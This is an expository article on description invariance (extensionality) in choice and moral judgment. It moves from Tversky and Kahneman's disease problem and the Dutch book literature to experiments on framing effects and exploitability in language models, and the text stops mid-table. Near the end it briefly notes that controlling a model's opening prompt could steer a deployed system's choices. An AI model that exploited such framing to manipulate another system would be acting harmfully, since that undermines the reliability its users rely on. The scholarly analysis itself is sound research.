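# Description Invariance in the Choices and Value Judgments of AI Systems

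## What description invariance asks of a chooser

Description invariance is a principle of rational choice. It requires a chooser, whether a person or a machine, to rank and judge options the same way when only the wording of their descriptions changes. Economists and philosophers also call it extensionality. Most theories of rational choice assume it, and much of the research on how people violate it grew out of one short questionnaire.

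Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. Two programmes could fight it. One group of 152 students read the programmes' results as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them as deaths.

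| | Results as lives saved (152 students) | Results as deaths (155 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | A: 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | C: 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% |
| Risky programme | B: 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is. Chosen by 28% | D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die. Chosen by 78% |

Each row of the table describes one programme in two ways. A and C are the same programme because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, and B and D are the same because if nobody is saved, all 600 die. This assumes that "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200, which some researchers dispute. All four entries have an expected toll of 400 deaths, yet support for the certain programme fell from 72 to 22 per cent when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved.

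Each student in these two groups saw only one version, so the percentages compare different people. But if the groups were alike, at least half the students would have picked A under one wording and D under the other, because 72 per cent and 78 per cent of the same population must overlap by at least 50 per cent of that population. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky reported that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. When shown their conflicting answers, people were typically puzzled, because they wanted to keep both answers and also be consistent.

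Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. When the programmes are described as saving lives, the reference point is 600 dead. Saving 200 then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the certain programme. When the programmes are described as costing lives, the reference point is nobody dead. Then 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer the gamble. If each life counted equally and people weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, they would be indifferent between the programmes under either description.

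### The requirement in symbols

Write o(d) for the option that a description d picks out, and v(d) for the value a chooser puts on that option when it comes under d. Description invariance is the condition

if o(d) = o(d′), then v(d) = v(d′).

In the disease problem, o(A) = o(C) and o(B) = o(D). Suppose a student strictly prefers A to B under one wording and D to C under the other. If invariance held for this student, then v(A) > v(B) = v(D) > v(C) = v(A), and v(A) would be greater than itself. So at least one of the equalities v(B) = v(D) and v(C) = v(A) must fail. For a chooser who compares options without scoring them, invariance means that replacing a description with an equivalent one doesn't change any comparison.

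Equivalently, invariance holds exactly when some function u, defined on the options themselves, gives v(d) = u(o(d)) for every description. The wording can then affect the value only by determining which option is being described. This suggests a procedure of first working out the option and then valuing it. Tversky and Kahneman discussed this procedure as "canonical representation" in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). People do it effortlessly in vision, where a white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. They do something similar when they remember what a sentence meant but forget whether its verb was active or passive. They have no such automatic process for choices. Business teachers tell students to restate every decision in terms of total assets, but Kahneman and Tversky remark that this is easier to recommend than to do.

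The requirement is weak in one respect, because it constrains pairs of evaluations but does not determine which evaluation is right. A student who takes the certain programme under both wordings satisfies it, and so does one who gambles under both. Someone who wanted as many deaths as possible could satisfy it too. It also does not help a person who has answered A and D decide which answer to drop, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that this is not obvious for the disease problem.

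Nothing in the formula is peculiar to choosing. The philosopher Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, states the principle for evaluations in general: any given object gets the same evaluation under alternative descriptions, where the object may be a person, a property or a state of affairs. Her example is a historian's judgment of oratory. Cicero and Tully are the same man, so whoever knows everything about him cannot rationally rate Cicero's speeches above Tully's. For moral judgment, let c(d) be the case that d describes and m(d) the verdict on it, whether "permissible", "wrong" or a number on a scale. The parallel requirement is

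if c(d) = c(d′), then m(d) = m(d′).

Somebody who condemns "breaking a promise to a friend" but excuses "not keeping a promise to a friend", with every other fact the same, violates description invariance. The verdict has to stay the same, though the word that expresses it may change. For example, "yes" to "Is this permissible?" and "no" to "Is this forbidden?" are the same verdict.

This requirement needs a standard for when two descriptions pick out the same object, and published statements of it use different standards. Fisher offers the plain version only for agents who are perfectly rational and know everything, so the facts determine whether two descriptions match. Kahneman and Tversky apply the requirement to versions of a problem that people recognise as equivalent when they see them together. The 1986 wording covers descriptions that the chooser "upon reflection" would count as the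 same problem. These standards agree for an agent who knows everything, but not for a student who has never heard that Cicero and Tully are the same man.

### Why the standard theories have no such axiom

Decision theorists usually state the conditions on rational preference as axioms. Transitivity, for example, requires anyone who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, to rank C at least as high as A. Description invariance is rarely listed as an axiom because theorists already assume it when they define preferences over options rather than over descriptions of them.

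The statistician Savage (1972) gives the clearest case in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg, perhaps rotten, beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Each act has one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten. For example, breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good, but destroys the five good eggs and leaves no omelet if it is rotten. Savage defines an act as a function from states of the world, such as the egg being rotten, to consequences. If two acts had the same consequences in every state, there would be "no point in considering them two different acts at all".

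"Break the egg into the bowl" and "add the egg straight to the other five" name the same function from states to consequences. Savage defines preference over these functions, and his first axiom implies that the chooser is indifferent between any function and itself. The same is true of the disease problem. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the risky programme works in one of them. A and C both assign "400 die" to all three states. B and D both assign "nobody dies" to the state where the programme works and "600 die" to the other two. A preference for A over B together with one for D over C can't be written in Savage's notation, because the four letters stand for only two functions.

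Savage counts anything that may happen to the person as a consequence, with examples ranging from money and health to the approval of friends and the will of God. Two acts are the same function only if their consequences are the same, but his formalism does not settle how finely to distinguish consequences.

The older theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which deals with lotteries whose probabilities the chooser knows, makes a similar assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists the theory's four axioms and mentions separately, as a technicality, that a lottery with further lotteries as prizes reduces to a simple one by the laws of probability. This is part of description invariance, and Tversky and Kahneman found people violating it. They offered 85 people a two-stage game. There was a 75 per cent chance that the game ended at the first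 stage with nothing. Otherwise the player received either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45, and had to choose between these before the game began. Of these people, 74 per cent chose the $30. A separate group of 81 chose directly between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. This is the same choice, since 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, but only 42 per cent chose the $30. The two-stage description made the $30 look certain, although the overall chance of winning it was only 25 per cent.

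Jeffrey (1965) reaches the same conclusion in a different way in *The Logic of Decision*. Savage puts states, acts and consequences in separate categories, while Jeffrey treats them all as propositions. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it holds, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. "The bridge is closed or the ferry is late" and "the ferry is late or the bridge is closed" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they express the same proposition. Since desirability attaches to propositions, both sentences have the same desirability. The same goes for any two logically equivalent sentences, however long it would take a person to discover the equivalence.

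An assumption built into the objects of a theory is hard to notice and hard to test from within the theory. Before an experimenter can compare people's answers with Savage's axioms, someone has to translate the questionnaire's wording into acts, states and consequences, and a violation of invariance happens before that translation is complete.

### "Extensionality" and "invariance"

The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that it would be absurd for a choice to depend on the form in which the options came. The economist Arrow (1981) called this property "extensionality" in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, an address to the Western Economic Association. He borrowed the term from logic, where a context is extensional if replacing one name with another name for the same thing does not change what is true. Applied to choice, it means that a rational chooser's pick depends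 on the set of available options, however that set is described. Arrow called the property "so elementary that we hardly notice it". His example is a shopper whose income doubles on the day that all prices double. The shopper can still afford exactly the same baskets of goods, although the figures describing the budget have changed, so economists assume that the shopper will buy the same basket.

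Arrow then gave a case in which people violate description invariance. Barbara McNeil and colleagues had shown doctors the results of surgery and of radiation for certain cancers. When the results were given as percentage chances of surviving, 84 per cent of the doctors preferred surgery. Only 50 per cent preferred it in a group that saw the same results as chances of dying, which are 100 per cent minus the chances of surviving.

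"Invariance" is Kahneman and Tversky's own word. In 1984 Kahneman and Tversky called it "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible". Two years later they made the claim into an argument about what a theory of choice can hope to do, and credited Arrow with the other name. Tversky and Kahneman arrange four principles behind the theory of expected utility (the theory that a rational agent maximises the probability-weighted average of the values of the outcomes) by how hard they are to give up:

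- *Cancellation.* A chooser should disregard any state of the world in which all the options lead to the same outcome. Many theorists reject this.
- *Transitivity.* Some theorists reject this as well.
- *Dominance.* An option that is better in one state and at least as good in every other is the one to take.
- *Invariance.* Nobody, they write, rejects it, and decision models assume it tacitly.

When experiments showed that people violate cancellation, theorists weakened expected utility theory to fit the results, and some did the same for transitivity. Tversky and Kahneman argue that dominance and invariance cannot be given up in this way, because a theory without them would no longer be a theory of rational choice. If people break rules that every theory of rational choice must keep, no single theory can correctly state how people should choose and also accurately describe how they do.

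The conclusion depends on both claims, but they are not equally well supported. Tversky and Kahneman base the claim that invariance is essential mostly on the intuition that a change in form shouldn't change the choice if the outcomes stay the same. That is plausible, but it isn't a proof. They were also more guarded in their 1981 article about what a violation means, allowing that it can be reasonable to act on the first framing that comes to mind, given the effort of looking for others.

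The descriptive half rests on experiments, and the 1981 article describes the effects as large and systematic but "by no means universal". *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) includes experiments that put such problems to people in conversation. The gain–loss effect on risky choices was strong when the dialogue was complex and weak when it was simple. A related effect, from describing a single attribute favourably or unfavourably, hardly appeared.

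### Four requirements that are easy to confuse with it

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as path dependence*, distinguish description invariance from procedure invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same however they are elicited. The standard counterexample to procedure invariance comes from experiments in which people choose one gamble over another, but often name a lower sum for the gamble they chose when asked what sure sum would be just as good as each. The wording of the gambles stays the same, and only the task changes.

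Description invariance is separate from the requirement that an option's value not depend on the other options available. To explain how preferences might run in a circle, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a buyer who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. The value of each car changes with the car it is compared to, even if its description stays the same. The philosopher John Broome replies that the value of a fully specified option should not vary with the alternatives, and that if the comparison really alters the option, the description should include that. Although his reply concerns how to specify options, it defends the requirement about alternatives rather than description invariance.

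**Order and format.** A voter who favours whichever candidate the ballot lists first is sensitive to order. On Arrow's broad formulation, this would count as a failure of extensionality, since a reversed list describes the same set. Experimenters still separate the effects of order from those of wording, because a habit of picking the first item can look like a response to wording or hide one. Changing the format sometimes changes the information too. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents some gambles as stated chances and others as lists of past payoffs. A list of twenty payoffs, fifteen of them $100, may come from a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of winning, so a reader who sees only this sample cannot know the exact chance.

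**Repetition.** A person might answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, with no change in wording. This is instability. It isn't always a fault, because someone who is indifferent between two options may take either. Savage suggests testing for indifference by adding a tiny bonus to one option and seeing whether the person then always chooses it. Stability and invariance are separate properties. A chooser who tosses a coin for every answer is as unstable as possible, but the wording has no effect on the answers. One who always picks A under the first wording of the disease problem and always picks D under the other is perfectly stable but violates invariance every time.

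### Putting the question to a language model

Repetition matters more with language models than with people. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text a user or experimenter supplies, called the prompt. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely fragments. With the usual settings, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

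To measure what a model prefers, an experimenter sends the same prompt many times and calculates the choice rate, which is the share of answers that pick a given option. Ge and colleagues ran each prompt ten times per model and calculated rates from the answers that contained a valid choice. They report that increasing this to fifty runs changed little. Ten runs is still a small sample for any single comparison. If a model has a 50% chance of choosing an option, the rate over ten runs has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points between two wordings could easily be chance. With samples this small, evidence has to come from many comparisons taken together.

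For a chooser of this sort, description invariance requires equivalent wordings to produce the same rate, apart from sampling error. A model's rate is a share of one system's runs, as though an experimenter had questioned the same person repeatedly and wiped their memory each time. Tversky and Kahneman's 72 per cent, by contrast, is a share of people, each of whom answered that version once.

Choice rates can also miss an effect of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a study of a model called Jev, varied the gain or loss wording and the order of the options separately. In one scenario, Jev took the certain option in every run under the gain wording. Under the loss wording, it took the certain option in all 250 runs that listed that option first, and took the gamble in 15 of the 250 runs that listed the gamble first. When the certain option came first, the loss wording changed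 no choices, but it raised the average probability that the model assigned to the gamble by about 32 percentage points.

Models also differ in how they reach an answer. Conversational models are trained mainly to reply directly, while reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length, often in several paragraphs of intermediate text, before answering. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and found that their risky choices fell into two clusters roughly along this line. The reasoning cluster included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the conversational cluster included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Open-weight models allowed a closer comparison because their makers publish several versions of the same system. The general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, while the version with extra training in mathematics behaved like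 the reasoning models.

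## The argument that wording-dependent choice is inconsistent and exploitable

Ramsey's remark about the form in which options are offered comes from *Truth and Probability* (1926), an essay on degrees of belief. He set out axioms for rational preference and argued that a consistent person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. He argued that anyone who broke those laws would be choosing by the form of the offer, which he called absurd. He added that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person, who would then lose whatever happened. He did not explain how the inconsistency and the loss are related, and philosophers have argued about it since.

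A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose you money however events turn out. In *Coherence*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms imagines a bookmaker who puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and the same value on a similar contract for Molly, but four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces, sell the bookmaker the combined one for four, and keep two ounces. If one of the horses wins, the pound the customer collects covers the pound they owe. The two separate contracts together pay exactly what the combined one pays, so the bookmaker has set two prices for the same payoff.

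### One ticket at two prices

A trader can do the same with a single ticket. Suppose the ticket pays $100 if at least one of two trains is late tomorrow, and nothing otherwise. An agent values it at $60 when it is described as "pays if either train is late" and at $40 when it is described as "pays unless both trains are on time", where "on time" means not late.

The trader offers the ticket for $58 under the first description, and the agent buys because it values the ticket at $60. The trader then offers $42 for it under the second description, and the agent sells because it now values the ticket at $40. The agent counts each trade as a $2 gain, but it ends up with no ticket and $16 less than it started with, before the trains have run, and after ten rounds it has lost $160.

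In general, if v(d) > v(d′) for a single option, the trader can take almost v(d) − v(d′) in each round. An agent with one price v can't lose in this way, because it never pays more than v or sells for less. But the trader's profit depends on a good many assumptions:

- The agent's valuations are real prices. It buys at anything below them and sells at anything above them.
- The trader picks the description for each trade, and the agent doesn't restate it.
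- The agent doesn't notice that it is buying and selling the same ticket, or notices and trades anyway.
- When it considers the first trade, it doesn't look ahead to the second.
- Both valuations stay the same throughout, even when the agent owns the ticket or has just lost $16.
- The agent cares only about the money, and trading is free.
- For more than one round, the agent must be willing to keep trading and have the cash to do so.
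- There is a trader who knows both prices and wants to profit from them.

The trader needs no inside knowledge about the trains. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes such arguments as attempts to show that a bookmaker could exploit the agent without knowing more than the agent does.

Whether the agent loses money depends on the trader's motive. If a trader sold the ticket for $38 under the second description and bought it back for $62 under the first, the agent would gain $24 a round. A possible sure gain seems as good a reason to have two prices as a possible sure loss is to avoid them. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this the "Czech book" argument. He also proposes repairing the sure-loss argument by assuming that the agent accepts every bet that is fair or favourable. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* concludes that the mere possibility of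 sure losses cannot show that such an agent is irrational.

### The loss as a symptom

Skyrms reads Ramsey in a way that avoids this difficulty. A general theory of how to post odds profitably would be complicated and would have little to do with the bookmaker's beliefs. For example, a bookmaker whose only customer always bet so as to lose money on inconsistent odds would do well to post them. On Skyrms's reading, the cunning bettor is only "a dramatic device", and the possible loss is a symptom of a deeper fault, the failure of extensionality. He defines a betting arrangement as a function from states of affairs to payoffs, much as Savage defined acts. The separate contracts on Stewball and Molly, taken together, are then the same arrangement as the combined contract, described differently.

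Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops this reading and calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency. An agent has it when it gives one thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at the same time. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Degrees of belief guide choices, so the price at which an agent would trade a ticket on a proposition can represent its degree of belief.
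2. An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability puts two prices on one option at the same time.
3. Putting two prices on one option at the same time is a flaw of rationality.
4. So degrees of belief that break the laws of probability are flawed.

The story of selling high and buying back low only illustrates premise 2, so the argument does not depend on anyone placing a bet.

For description invariance itself, premise 2 is trivial, because an agent whose valuation of an option changes with the wording has two prices for it by definition. But this also means that the argument can't independently prove invariance. Premise 3 already is the requirement of invariance, restricted to evaluations that guide choice and that the agent holds at one time. Armendt more or less accepts this, remarking that it is difficult to find more fundamental principles from which to argue for the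 requirement. The argument does make clear what someone who doubts invariance would have to defend.

Armendt's norm regulates how an agent specifies its interests, and it applies even when the agent loses nothing. A norm of promoting one's goals would rule out having two prices for the same ticket only when the agent loses something by it, and an agent who never meets the trader loses nothing. But an agent has to specify its interests before it can promote them. Suppose someone offers it the ticket once, for $50, with both descriptions side by side and no further trades. Nobody is exploiting the agent, but it should buy on one valuation and decline on the other. It can't follow advice to promote its goals until it has settled what the ticket is worth.

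Since the norm is separate from the loss, other considerations can outweigh it. If an eccentric paid $1,000 to anyone who kept two prices for the ticket, keeping them would be worth an occasional $16 loss. Armendt says that in such cases rational choice might sometimes yield irrational belief. The prize makes the inconsistency worth having but doesn't remove it. He also doesn't think the flaw makes an agent crazy or blameworthy, since it may be minor or arise in a complicated situation.

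The words "at the same time" exclude ordinary changes of mind. Trades take time, so a critic could say that the agent changed its mind between the purchase and the sale. Armendt replies that beliefs normally last from one moment to the next, and that the story can assume this without proof. That assumption is fair in a thought experiment, but an experimenter has to support it, because two answers given at different times are evidence of a divided mind only if the valuations behind them would otherwise have stayed the same.

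### Bets whose values do not add up

Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of agent that break the laws of probability without giving the same thing two prices. One is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because it hasn't heard of the proof, so its single price for a ticket on the theorem is too low. The other has the same confidence in every proposition. Suppose it values every $100 ticket at $50. Rewording a proposition doesn't change its prices, but in a race with three runners it will pay $150 for tickets on all three and collect $100. So a sure loss isn't a reliable sign that an agent's prices depend on wording.

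Frederic Schick's objection, in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), explains how this can happen. Schick argued that the value of several bets together need not be the sum of their separate values. Armendt writes out what the argument needs when p and q cannot both be true:

V(bet on p) + V(bet on q) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on "p or q").

The second equality follows from description invariance, because the two bets together pay what the single bet pays. The first equality is additivity, and Armendt concedes that consistency alone does not require it. In his example, somebody has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would prefer a $6 cab. They would risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, and would accept the same bet on five. They won't take both bets, because if they lost both they would have to walk.

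Skyrms replies that the payoffs should be in units of utility, so that they already include the misery of walking, and defines the combination of two bets as the one whose utility in each state is the sum of theirs. The bus fare then doesn't refute the argument, just as getting less than two quarts from mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol doesn't refute arithmetic. Armendt replies that anyone who gives extra weight to compounded losses should already have rejected an earlier assumption, that a person's odds stay the same when the stakes double. But he admits that this doesn't cover packages worth more than their parts, as when somebody would pay more for a broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones. He can only say that nobody has shown such cases to be pervasive, which leaves a gap in the argument for the laws of probability.

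Schick's objection is much weaker against description invariance, which requires only the second equality. In the train ticket example, the agent can avoid the loss by refusing the trades as a package, even if it likes each one separately, because together they amount to paying $58, receiving $42 and keeping nothing. But the agent still values the ticket at $60 under one description and $40 under the other.

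### Seeing the trades coming

An agent with foresight can also avoid the loss by declining to buy at $58, because it predicts that it will later sell at $42. The Encyclopedia entry grants that an agent can always prevent a sure loss by refusing to bet, but treats this as irrelevant when the complaint is about the agent's evaluations. Predicting the second trade also requires the agent to know that the trader will buy back the same ticket, and therefore that both descriptions fit it. The agent may then settle on a single price. If it keeps both prices, it has something like what José Luis Bermúdez calls quasi-cyclical preferences, which he denies are cyclical, and it still has no settled response to the single offer at $50.

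An agent could instead deny that the two descriptions refer to the same option. Armendt regards this as crucial, because it is not irrational to buy an expensive thing and sell a different, cheaper one. If a seller says "late" because they have heard about a delay, the wording is informative, and a buyer can reasonably pay more. Whether the agent is buying or selling can also matter. The Encyclopedia entry cites Darrell Rowbottom's point that the buyer of a bet pays now and may collect later, while the seller collects now and may pay later. An experimenter who compares a buying price with a selling price may therefore be comparing two different deals.

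Skyrms himself asks why degrees of belief should be extensional when belief notoriously is not. He answers that the sameness of the two betting arrangements follows immediately from elementary logic. This answer works for the horses and the trains, but it helps less when the sameness depends on a fact the agent doesn't know, as with Cicero and Tully, or on a long proof.

### Artificial agents and dominated strategies

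Some writers on AI safety use the risk of exploitation to predict how AI systems will behave. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* describes the persistent thought that future systems may come to maximise expected utility because doing so protects them from money pumps. In a money pump, as Gustafsson (2022) explains it, an agent with circular preferences accepts a series of swaps and ends up paying to return to where it started. Proponents of the prediction often cite theorems that supposedly show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They conclude that advanced agents will maximise expected utility, because such agents won't follow dominated strategies.

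Elliott Thornley, one of the critics Goldstein cites, argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Losses don't appear in their theorem, in Savage's, or in the one behind Jeffrey's theory. The Dutch book theorem does concern losses, but it constrains degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

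Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. If it were indifferent, the added dollar would make it prefer the egg. A trader could lead such an agent to swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar worse off. But its preferences don't require it to accept both swaps. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it previously turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the trades and its own later choices, this policy never makes it act against a preference.

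This argument doesn't excuse sensitivity to wording. An agent with incomplete preferences can satisfy description invariance, as long as the same gaps appear under every wording. The protective policy doesn't help the agent with two prices either. Once the agent has paid $58 for the ticket, keeping it leaves the agent $18 down on the $40 valuation, and selling it for $42 leaves the agent $16 down. The policy rules out both options because the agent earlier turned down the chance to stay level. The agent could have avoided a loss only by declining the first trade.

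Thornley's point undermines the prediction that capable AI systems must become invariant to avoid losing money. The theorems about expected utility can't establish that prediction, because they assume invariance. The $16 loss depends on assumptions about foresight and trading partners that may not hold for a capable system. As Skyrms and Armendt read it, Ramsey's charge of inconsistency doesn't depend on the loss, so Thornley's point doesn't affect it.

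### Whether a next-word predictor can be consistent

Goldstein makes the stronger claim that the way language models produce answers guarantees incoherence. He assumes that an ideally rational model would be "semantically coherent", meaning that its probabilities for possible answers depend on the propositions the questions express. For example, its probability of answering "yes" to "is A true?" should equal its probability of answering "no" to "is A not true?". This condition is close to description invariance, applied to the probabilities from which the model picks the next word. Goldstein then argues that even a model that meets this condition will contradict itself.

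Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model divides its probability among three views of how likely they are:

| View | Probability the model gives it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model will follow the first view and put A at 30 per cent and B at 40 per cent. But the other two views both put "A or B" at 30 per cent, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it. In a betting game with tickets that pay out $100, the model would buy separate tickets on A and B for a total of $70 and sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happened. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three views and arrive at 21 per cent for A, 25 per cent for B and 46 per cent for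 "A or B", which is the sum of the first two.

The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.2 to each of B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6, so a trader can run a money pump. If the software draws answers at random instead, the same question can produce a price of $30 on one run and $10 on the next, and a trader can profit from this instability without changing the wording.

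The argument requires the model to remain uncertain about which answer to give. Goldstein thinks that training ensures this, because human text is varied and developers penalise extreme predictions. This empirical claim seems doubtful for questions whose answers the model can calculate. Goldstein also concedes that his guarantee fails within a single conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers of 30 and 40 per cent could become nearly certain that the next answer should be 70. A reasoning model could write out the three views within a single reply, average them and answer 21 per cent almost every time. If it did this reliably in separate conversations, its answers would be consistent across them too. "Never" therefore looks too strong, though Goldstein is right that next-word prediction does not ensure such reliability.

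*Revealed Rationality* (2026) discusses findings that language models can be exploited through Dutch books and money pumps, and concludes that their violations of rationality are open to intervention. It also cites Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), who found that later generations of models depart less from rational choice. This is compatible with Goldstein's claim, which is only that some incoherence must remain. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for Dutch books against language-model agents and tests extensionality separately from two laws of probability: an event must be at least as probable as any narrower event it contains, and the probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to one. Testing it separately makes sense because a model that assigns probabilities to descriptions instead of events has no single probability of an event for those laws to constrain. The search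 shows only whether a model can be Dutch-booked, since the size of the sure loss depends on the stakes.

Keeping all the questions in one conversation does more to prevent exploitable bets than to remove the effect of wording. Suppose a model reads the disease problem in terms of lives saved and chooses the certain programme. It then reads the version about deaths, sees its earlier answer and chooses the certain programme again. Its answers agree, so nobody can exploit a difference between them. But if it had read the version about deaths first, it might have gambled both times. Its choices would then still depend on which wording came first, and anyone who controlled the opening prompt could use that to steer a deployed system.

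## When two descriptions really describe the same option

Valuing an option differently under two descriptions is a fault only if both descriptions are of the same option. Writers on framing use several standards for deciding when two descriptions match, and they disagree about whether any of the descriptions in the disease problem do. Four of these standards can be put in a rough order.

| Standard | Example | Why the descriptions match |
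|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | "Programme A: 200 people will be saved" and "Programme C: 200 people will be saved" | Only the label differs |
| Logical equivalence | "All the patients recovered" and "None of the patients failed to recover" | Each follows from the other by logic alone |
| Equivalence given stated facts | "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" | Each follows from the other if exactly 600 people are at risk, the numbers are exact, and everyone who isn't saved dies |
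| Information equivalence | "Half full" and "half empty", from a speaker known to have tossed a coin to pick the phrase | A listener learns the same things from either |

The first three standards count progressively more pairs of descriptions as the same, so a requirement based on a later one is harder for the chooser to meet. Information equivalence instead narrows the set by excluding pairs that state the same facts but would leave a listener with different beliefs. The beliefs can differ because speakers rarely choose their words at random.

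Every version of description invariance covers options that are merely relabelled, but the versions differ on which other descriptions count as equivalent. Jeffrey's theory uses logical equivalence. Savage's uses equivalence given the facts, because whoever sets up the problem builds the facts into the states and consequences. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments also use equivalence given the facts, provided that the chooser would accept on reflection that the descriptions match. For agents who know everything, Fisher extends the requirement to all facts, stated or not. In *Framing effects and rationality*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie argue that only information-equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same decision, and they write that the version based on logical equivalence "has no standing as a normative principle".

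### "At least 200 people will be saved"

The argument that A and C are the same programme is that 600 − 200 = 400. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, the psychologist Mandel (2015) calls this "proof by arithmetic" and objects that it works only if readers take the numbers as exact. People often use a number as a minimum. For example, someone who says "I have $20" when asked whether they can pay a $20 fare may have more.

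If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, programme A saves between 200 and 600 people. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, programme C saves at most 200. Suppose a reader expects each true figure to be 50 above the stated minimum. Then A saves 250 people, while the gamble saves an average of 200. Under C, 450 people die, while an average of 400 die under the gamble. A reader who wants to save as many people as possible should choose A under the first wording and the gamble under the second, which is the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found.

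The sure options are easy to read this way because their descriptions are incomplete. A omits what happens to the other 400 people, and C omits what happens to the other 200, whereas the gambles cover all 600 people in either outcome.

Mandel (2014) tested the idea in three experiments, which *Rationalising framing effects* (Fisher, 2020) describes. In the first experiment, the same people answered both wordings, with unrelated tasks in between. The wording had a large effect when the sure options contained "at least" and no significant effect when they contained "exactly".

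The second experiment used separate groups of about 38 people and a story about 600 people stranded in a war-torn region. With neither phrase added, 58 per cent chose the sure option under the gain wording and 26 per cent under the loss wording. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59 and 43 per cent. Mandel counted this as no effect because the remaining gap of 16 points was not statistically significant. But with groups of this size, the gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so the result is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the 32-point gap found with neither phrase added.

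In the third experiment, Mandel asked people how they had read the number in the sure option. With the usual incomplete description, 64 per cent said "at least", 30 per cent "exactly" and 6 per cent "at most". Other groups read a complete description, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Of these, only 24 per cent said "at least" and 59 per cent said "exactly", and the gain or loss wording had no significant effect on choices when both options were described completely. The wording affected choices only among people who reported an "at least" reading. Overall, 76 per cent of people had chosen the option that was better on their own reading. People reported their reading after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that fitted their choice.

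### Larger experiments with exact and complete descriptions

In *Exactly*, the psychologists Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the second experiment online with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect of wording even with "exactly" in the sure options. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs the disease problem in class every year with "exactly" in the text. Over two years and 250 students, 63 per cent chose to save exactly 200 lives, but only 25 per cent chose to let exactly 400 people die. Mandel replied that Simmons and Nelson's results don't differ significantly from his. According to Fisher, Mandel also found it puzzling that participants in the repeat hardly distinguished "exactly" from "at least".

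Adding "exactly" leaves the sure option incomplete. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, removed the omissions as well. His final sample was 1,697 adults in the United States. Each of them made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, always with the same kind of wording. The descriptions mentioned the good part of an outcome, the bad part, or both. Translated into the numbers of the disease problem, three of his comparisons came out as follows:

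| What the descriptions mentioned | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Gap |
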